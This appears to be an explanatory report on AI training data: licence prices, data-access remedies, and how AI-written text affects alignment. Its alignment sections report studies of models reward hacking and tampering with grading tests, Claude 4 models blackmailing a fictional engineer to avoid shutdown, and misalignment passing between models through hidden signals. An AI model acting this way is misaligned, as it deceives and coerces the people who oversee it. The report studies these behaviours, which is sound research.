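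Aaron Chatterji and colleagues counted about 18 billion messages a week from ChatGPT's users in July 2025. At 30 tokens a message, that is 28 trillion tokens a year, about as much as all the usable pre-ChatGPT text in Common Crawl. Much of the users' text is repetitive, some of it is pasted AI-written text, and users can refuse to let OpenAI train on it. But OpenAI gets a new supply every year that no competitor can download.

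### What licence prices show

If clean old text were scarce and valuable, we would expect AI companies to pay more for it than for new text. Most contracts are secret, but some prices have appeared in press reports, company filings and court papers. The amounts of text below are rough assumptions: 40 tokens for each of Reddit's 16 billion comments and 100 for each of its billion posts; 13 million articles of 700 words in the *New York Times* archive; 150 new *Times* articles of 1,000 words a day; and 120,000 tokens for a book.

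| Deal | Price | Text | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Reddit | $60 million a year | 740 billion tokens | About $80 |
| Amazon and *The New York Times*, if it pays for the archive | $20–25 million a year | 12 billion tokens | About $1,900 |
| The same, if it pays for new articles | $20–25 million a year | 73 million tokens | About $300,000 |
| Anthropic's book settlement | $3,000 a work | 120,000 tokens | $25,000 |
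| HarperCollins' book licence | $5,000 a title for three years | 120,000 tokens | $42,000 |

The highest price is nearly 4,000 times the lowest, partly because the companies paid for different things. Google gets a continuous feed of Reddit posts that it can also show in its products. Amazon may train on *Times* articles and present summaries and excerpts through its assistant Alexa. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years in cash and credits, covers current and archived articles and lets ChatGPT display them. The settlement only resolved legal claims against Anthropic over past downloads.

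Book and journal publishers come closest to selling old text on its own. HarperCollins offered its authors a deal for older nonfiction titles that split $5,000 equally between author and publisher. Wiley earned $23 million by giving one AI developer access to books it had already published. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, received an initial $10 million from Microsoft in a deal with further annual payments.

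None of these reported deals sets a higher price for text from before 2022. The high price of older books could reflect careful editing, specialist knowledge or the fear of lawsuits as much as their age. The HarperCollins licence costs $42,000 per million tokens, while the same amount of new writing would cost about $32,000 under the earlier wage assumptions. A contract with separate rates for one publisher's old and new titles would be a better test of whether age raises the price.

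Low prices like Reddit's are also weak evidence that text has little value. Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, show why writers may earn little even with full property rights. In their model, each writer provides an imperfect estimate of the best answer to a question, and the writers' errors are correlated because their work overlaps. One AI company combines the estimates. If *N* writers each have precision *k*, and the correlation between any two writers' errors is ρ, the combined precision is:

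combined precision = *Nk* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With 100 writers and a correlation of 0.5, the combined precision is 1.98 times that of a single writer, and removing one writer lowers this figure by only 0.0002. A company that paid each writer for that loss alone would pay all 100 of them about 1 percent of what their work is worth together. Anyone who sells an article is in effect also selling part of what other writers know about the subject, which lowers the price for everyone.

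A newspaper's report of the 2008 financial crisis overlaps with hundreds of others, so an AI developer can do without any one of them. An archive has more bargaining power when it is the only record of something, such as a small town's council meetings, or the only large collection of text in a language. An exclusive licence to such an archive could give one company an advantage that token counts would not show. The best-known deals are not exclusive. Reddit, for example, has sold access to both Google and OpenAI.

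### Ways to widen access

European competition law offers three ways to gain access to someone else's data, according to Burden and colleagues. Regulators can void an exclusive clause that shuts out competitors, or require access to a dataset as a condition of a merger. Otherwise, a newcomer has to show that a dominant company is abusing its position by refusing access without good reason. Such cases take years, and data holders can cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy in their defence. A 2021 German provision made these claims easier but has not yet proved effective. A young AI company that depends on investors is also unlikely to risk its survival on a lawsuit against Google.

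Several other remedies would avoid a court case in every dispute:

| Remedy | What a newcomer gets | Privacy risk | Concentration risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data trust | Old text, or supervised training on it | One breach could expose the whole collection | One institution decides who may train |
| Compulsory licence | Permission, but not a copy | Low for published work | High fees favour rich companies |
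| Data intermediary | One contract for many writers' work | Low for published work | The intermediary could become a monopoly |
| Library corpora | Books, newspapers and journals | Low for old books, higher for saved websites | Low if anyone can download them |
| Data-sharing duty | Search records or user data | High | Large competitors benefit too |

Burden and colleagues favour a data trustee that would store surviving text from before 2022 and keep adding verified human writing. An international fund could charge for commercial training, pass some of the money to contributors and give noncommercial researchers free access. For sensitive data, they suggest federated learning, in which the trustee trains a copy of the model on its own computers and releases only the changes to the model's internal numbers. A large pretraining run would be difficult to do this way because the trustee would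 need thousands of chips. Federated learning also does not guarantee privacy, since a model can memorise a passage and repeat it. The researchers warn that hackers could steal a central collection or secretly add false material, and that the trustee would have to stay independent for decades.

Compulsory licences already exist in music. In the United States, anyone may record a cover version of a published song by paying a set fee. The usefulness of a similar licence for text would depend mostly on the rate. At the rate in Google's deal with Reddit, licensing 15 trillion tokens would cost about $1.2 billion a year, which the largest AI companies could pay but few start-ups could. At HarperCollins' rate, it would cost $630 billion, more than any company could pay. The licence would also be of little use to a newcomer without a copy of the text.

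Farboodi and colleagues propose a data intermediary that would negotiate for many writers at once and divide the royalties among them. They argue that it could stop writers from undercutting each other, but they call their design preliminary. An intermediary that controlled most of a language's newspapers could use the same bargaining power to charge newcomers whatever it liked or give its largest customer better terms.

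Requiring companies to share search or user data carries the greatest privacy risk. In 2006 the internet company AOL released 20 million searches with the names removed, and reporters soon identified one of the users from her searches. Strong anonymisation reduces this risk but also removes the unusual searches that a small search engine most needs. Mandatory sharing may also help companies that are already powerful. The European order would benefit OpenAI, which has more chatbot users than any start-up.

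Library corpora have fewer drawbacks, at least for books and newspapers. Norway's National Library and several universities found some evidence of their value by training models with and without copyrighted books and newspapers. This material improved overall results on Norwegian tests, although fiction seemed to make them worse. A government could pay publishers once for the right to include such text in a corpus that every developer may use. For a smaller language, this might help newcomers more than access to any company's old web crawl.

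For English web text, the most useful measure is to keep the public archives intact. Newcomers can get the old web today because Common Crawl still distributes its old files, but publishers are pressing it to delete their articles. If it deleted them, the claim that latecomers cannot get clean text would be closer to true. At 7,000 bytes a page, the plain text of the roughly 230 billion captures from before ChatGPT would fit on about 80 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. Several national libraries could each keep a copy, with rules for removing private information and deciding who may train on the rest.

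## What does the change mean for alignment data?

The way web text describes AI probably matters more for alignment than whether an AI wrote it. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. Developers do most alignment work in post-training, using example conversations, human preferences and graded tasks. The spread of AI-written text could interfere with alignment in three ways. Web pages about AI may shape how a model behaves when it plays the part of an AI. A model may pick up hidden traits from text that another model wrote. And people paid for their own judgements may get them from a chatbot. This last problem threatens alignment data most directly, because about a third of online workers used AI in the studies that have measured such use.

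### What models learn about AI in pretraining

Anthropic describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate the characters in its training text, from real people to science-fiction robots. Post-training then teaches the model to play one character, a helpful assistant. If most of the AIs in the pretraining text lie or resist being switched off, the assistant may do the same in situations that post-training did not cover. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

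In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. Another got the same text without most of the pages about AI or about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which made up 9 percent of the text. Two more got ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices, with the AIs behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

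The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned answer this often:

| Text about AI | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
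| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the scores of 45 and 51 percent show little preference either way. The clearest result is the improvement from training on the documents about well-behaved AIs. Language models such as GPT-5 Mini wrote those documents, so the best-behaved model had trained on extra AI-written text.

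Post-training did not erase the difference. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned answer 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already been trained on examples of it. They had the resources for only one training run for each mixture, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

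OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from March 2026, for a stronger model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about misbehaving ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning but not in safety. On the two-answer questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, and in tasks where the model acted as an agent, the two sets of documents made no consistent difference. In some of the conversation tests, both copies trained on the documents did better than the third. Raising the subject of alignment may therefore have mattered more than how the AIs in the documents behaved.

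Anthropic's experiments fall between these results. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the user wanted. One set of documents claimed that Anthropic's model Claude often does this, and another claimed that it never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. In the largest model of one series, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and the second lowered it to 3.5 percent. Realistic post-training then removed the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code. Some milder effects, including a tendency to agree with the user's politics, weakened but persisted.

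*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats, so that when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. In one test, for example, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of principles for the model) cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

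Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic publicly said the "original source" of the blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil. The experiments do not establish this, because they show that good stories reduce the behaviour, but nobody retrained Claude without the bad ones. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas also brought misbehaviour in these tests nearly to zero, so better post-training can make up for unhelpful pretraining text.

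Documents can also affect what a model learns from its post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the written rules, or specification, each was meant to follow. Two models given identical alignment training afterwards could end up with different values.

None of this gives developers much reason to prefer text from before ChatGPT. That text has no ChatGPT transcripts and hardly any discussion of current models, but it includes HAL 9000, the Terminator, and years of argument about whether intelligent machines would turn on people. About 95 percent of the ordinary text in the Tice experiment came from DCLM, a corpus built from Common Crawl files from before 2023. So most of the AI-related pages whose removal lowered the misaligned share from 45 to 31 percent must have been older than ChatGPT.

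Newer web text could make a model better or worse aligned. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that the chatbots in web text are overwhelmingly well behaved, while experts tend to discuss how easily people can trick them, and writing about future AI focuses on misalignment. A developer worried about this balance can add or remove documents. In the Tice experiment, adding suitable documents equal to 1 percent of the text worked much better than removing 9 percent of it.

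### Hidden traits in another model's output

A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and gave a fuller account in *Nature*, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In the main experiment, they instructed a "teacher", GPT-4.1 nano, to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent.

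Harmful traits transferred the same way. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in many other situations, so the researchers used such a model as a teacher. A student trained on numbers the teacher generated gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10 percent of the time. A student trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems did so about 8 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for control models.

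Cloud and colleagues also proved why this can happen when both models start with the same parameters. Suppose training moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. This changes its output on some input by about *g*·Δ, where *g* measures how sensitive the output is to each parameter. If the student takes one small step to match the new output, then in the simplest case it moves by:

student's step = η × (*g*·Δ) × *g*

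Here η is a positive number that sets the step size. Multiplying the step by Δ shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

student's step · Δ = η × (*g*·Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so whatever the input was about, the student moves towards the teacher or, rarely, at right angles to it. A student with different starting parameters has a different *g* and a different initial output, so the result is no longer a square and the direction is no longer guaranteed.

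The experiments fit this explanation. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between models with different starting points. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, but they reportedly share a starting point.

Later studies found transfer between unrelated models, though it was much weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on numbers from a copy of itself that favored cats named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same numbers did so in a few percent. For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo ran thousands of trials with small open models. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students had a stronger preference than any control, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, two families with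 different designs, 14 percent of students had a stronger preference than any control, and the median rise among them was 2.5 points.

Answers to everyday requests are closer to web text than lists of numbers are. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used such answers to pass a teacher model's skill at counting letters in words to a student model, after removing any answers that mentioned letters or spelling. The student's accuracy rose by up to 32.5 points when it shared the teacher's base model, the version that comes out of pretraining. A student from another model family gained nothing, although it could learn the skill when the researchers taught it directly.

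The effect may be fragile even within a model family. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on instead of all its parameters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also usually disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer after training all the parameters, though in a model with only 160 million.

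Unlike these experiments, a web crawl mixes the output of many companies' models with human writing, and people have edited much of the AI-written part. A new model also starts pretraining from random parameters, not from those of GPT-4.1. Hidden transfer from the open web is therefore unlikely to be strong. However, Draganov and others have passed preferences between model families through ordinary prose. This may be normal learning from meaning rather than a hidden signal, because prose can carry hints that a filter misses.

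The effect is more worrying when a company trains a model on the output of its own earlier models, which may share the new model's base model. If an earlier model is misaligned, its apparently harmless answers could pass the misalignment on. Collecting text from before 2022 would not prevent this, but recording which model wrote each training example would help.

### When people pass on a chatbot's judgements

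Developers often pay people to compare two answers from a model and choose the better one. They use these choices, called preference data, to train the model towards answers that people like. Researchers also pay people to answer questions about their values, then check whether a model's answers match. Both methods rely on participants giving their own judgements.

Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues tested that assumption in June 2023 by paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to summarise medical abstracts. From the text and the workers' keystrokes, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. The sample was only 44 workers. In a larger follow-up that year, the estimate was about 30 percent. Asking people not to use a model and making it harder to copy and paste cut this by about half.

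Survey respondents use AI too. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. The share of answers written with AI was probably lower, because the 34 percent includes anyone who had ever done so. The team also found that AI-generated answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups, than human answers from studies done before ChatGPT. Dolezal and colleagues found a similar difference on the web, where AI-written pages had an average positivity score of 0.70 and human-written pages 0.34.

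These rates are from the early years of chatbots, when people had to copy each question into the chatbot by hand. In 2025 Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys by itself and passed 99.8 percent of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents. His result shows that such fraud is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveys researchers who collect data this way about the signs of AI use they have noticed, the detectors they have tried, and whether they used AI to fill in the questionnaire.

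The bias is easy to calculate. If a fraction *a* of judgements come from a chatbot, the measured preference is:

measured share = (1 − *a*) × human share + *a* × chatbot share

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a blunt answer to a flattering one, but a chatbot chooses the blunt answer only 20 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the judgements come from the chatbot, the measured share favouring the blunt answer is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20, or 48 percent. Most judgements now favour the flattering answer, so a model trained on these data would learn to flatter. Hiring more people from the same pool would not help, because collecting more judgements does not reduce the bias.

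The recorded share of a minority opinion can shrink in the same way. If 20 percent of people hold a view that the chatbot never expresses, and the chatbot writes 30 percent of the answers to a survey, the view will appear in only 14 percent of the answers. A developer who used that survey to check a model's values might wrongly conclude that the model represented the minority fairly.

The published rates of chatbot use are for written answers, where a chatbot saves the most work. Choosing between two answers takes less effort, so fewer people may cheat. But cheating is harder to catch there, because a click leaves no text for a detector to check. AI companies also hire vetted specialists, who may behave differently from anonymous online workers. No AI company has published the rate for its own preference data.

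### Is post-training protected from the web?

Dolezal and colleagues expect AI-written web text to have little effect on post-training and alignment, because developers mostly use newly generated data or data from training environments. They are right that little of this material comes directly from a web crawl. The grade on a programming task, for example, depends on whether the code passes its tests, regardless of how much web text is AI-written.

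But new alignment data can have the same problems as web text. Language models generate much of it, and the Anthropic team's best training conversations were ones that Claude had drafted and then rewritten. However, a model picks up hidden traits most easily from closely related models. People produce some of the remaining data, but the studies of online workers suggest that they may use chatbots too.

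The view also treats post-training as separate from earlier training. Researchers disagree about whether expectations from pretraining survive post-training. They did in the Tice and Kutasov experiments, but in OpenAI's test they mostly failed to affect realistic behaviour. OpenAI used only 340 million tokens of documents, compared with about 5.5 billion in the main Tice experiment, so the results are hard to compare. Nobody outside the AI companies can currently run the comparison on one of the strongest models.

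### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers now use old archives to build "vintage" language models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date. Because these models are not trained on accounts of later events, researchers can use them to test what a model can infer without having seen the answer in training. They can also test whether a behaviour depends on training on text about AI.

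| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |

The largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text from FineWeb, using the same design and amount of computing power. The twin did better on most tests, though talkie was close on basic language and number skills. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge. Given some example programs, talkie could write very simple Python code, although its training text predates the language. Levine and colleagues also mention a harder test, proposed by Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, of whether a model trained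 on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Twins like these could help settle the argument about blackmail. Researchers could give both models the same post-training, then place each in a story that reveals its owner's plan to replace it. If the vintage model also made threats, the behaviour would not depend on reading about modern AI. If it didn't, the cause would be less clear, since the vintage model may be too weak to identify a threat as an option. Levine and colleagues suggest using vintage models to study how training text shapes a model's dispositions, but they report no test of this kind.

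However, a 1930 cut-off removes far more than AI. To isolate the effect of text from the ChatGPT era, researchers would need models with cut-offs only a few years apart, such as one trained on text up to 2021 and another on text up to 2024. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists ChronoGPT, a family of models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Its makers wanted to test forecasts without hindsight, not to study alignment. Such yearly models have at most 4 billion parameters, so they may be too weak for tests that require planning and tool use.

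**There is too little text.** Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of FineWeb's 15 trillion. Scanning errors also make that text less useful. In controlled tests, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Levine and colleagues think they can collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT.

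Text written after the cut-off date can get into the training data, for example when an old book has a modern introduction or a catalogue gives the wrong date. An early version of talkie could name the president of the United States in 1936, and the current one has information about the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes removing library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the text for TypewriterLM, but says that removing every trace is still difficult. The team checked the cut-off by measuring how well the model predicted descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It predicted events after 1913 less well, while a modern Llama model showed little change across the whole period. The comparison helps because later events might be harder to predict for other reasons. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese,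 also recommends comparing results with a control model.

Post-training brings modern influences into vintage models. These models need some training before they can hold a conversation, and the usual examples come from modern people or chatbots. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but later used Claude to judge talkie's answers. After this process, a smaller version wrote in lists, like a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building every answer from a passage written before 1913 and allowing only words from that passage, plus common ones such as "the". A modern model still wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people then checked for later knowledge.

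This last problem matters most for alignment tests. If researchers use a modern chatbot to train a vintage model how to behave, they can no longer tell whether its behaviour comes from the old text or from the chatbot.

### What old text cannot supply

Old text records what some people valued at the time. Almost 98 percent of the text behind TypewriterLM comes from Harvard's digitised library books, so it mainly represents people who could publish a book and whose books a university library kept. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture and values of its sources and can give offensive answers. Training an assistant to follow those values would bring back views on race and the role of women that most people now reject.

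An archive from 2021 reflects norms much closer to today's, but it contains little about situations that AI has created since then. People had hardly begun to discuss whether an agent with access to a company's email should report fraud it finds there, or how a chatbot should respond to someone who relies on it every day for companionship. A model can apply older principles about honesty or privacy to these cases, but the principles may conflict, and only people living with the technology can say which outcome they would accept.

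Developers therefore need new human judgements, and they need to know that people made them. If they need only a small number, they can afford to pay people to work under observation. Collecting judgements in person would also make it harder for participants to consult a chatbot, but it would limit who could take part.

Old surveys can help check new ones. If answers to a question varied widely in 2019 but are much more alike in an online survey today, opinion may have changed or more respondents may be using AI. Asking the same question face to face would help show which.
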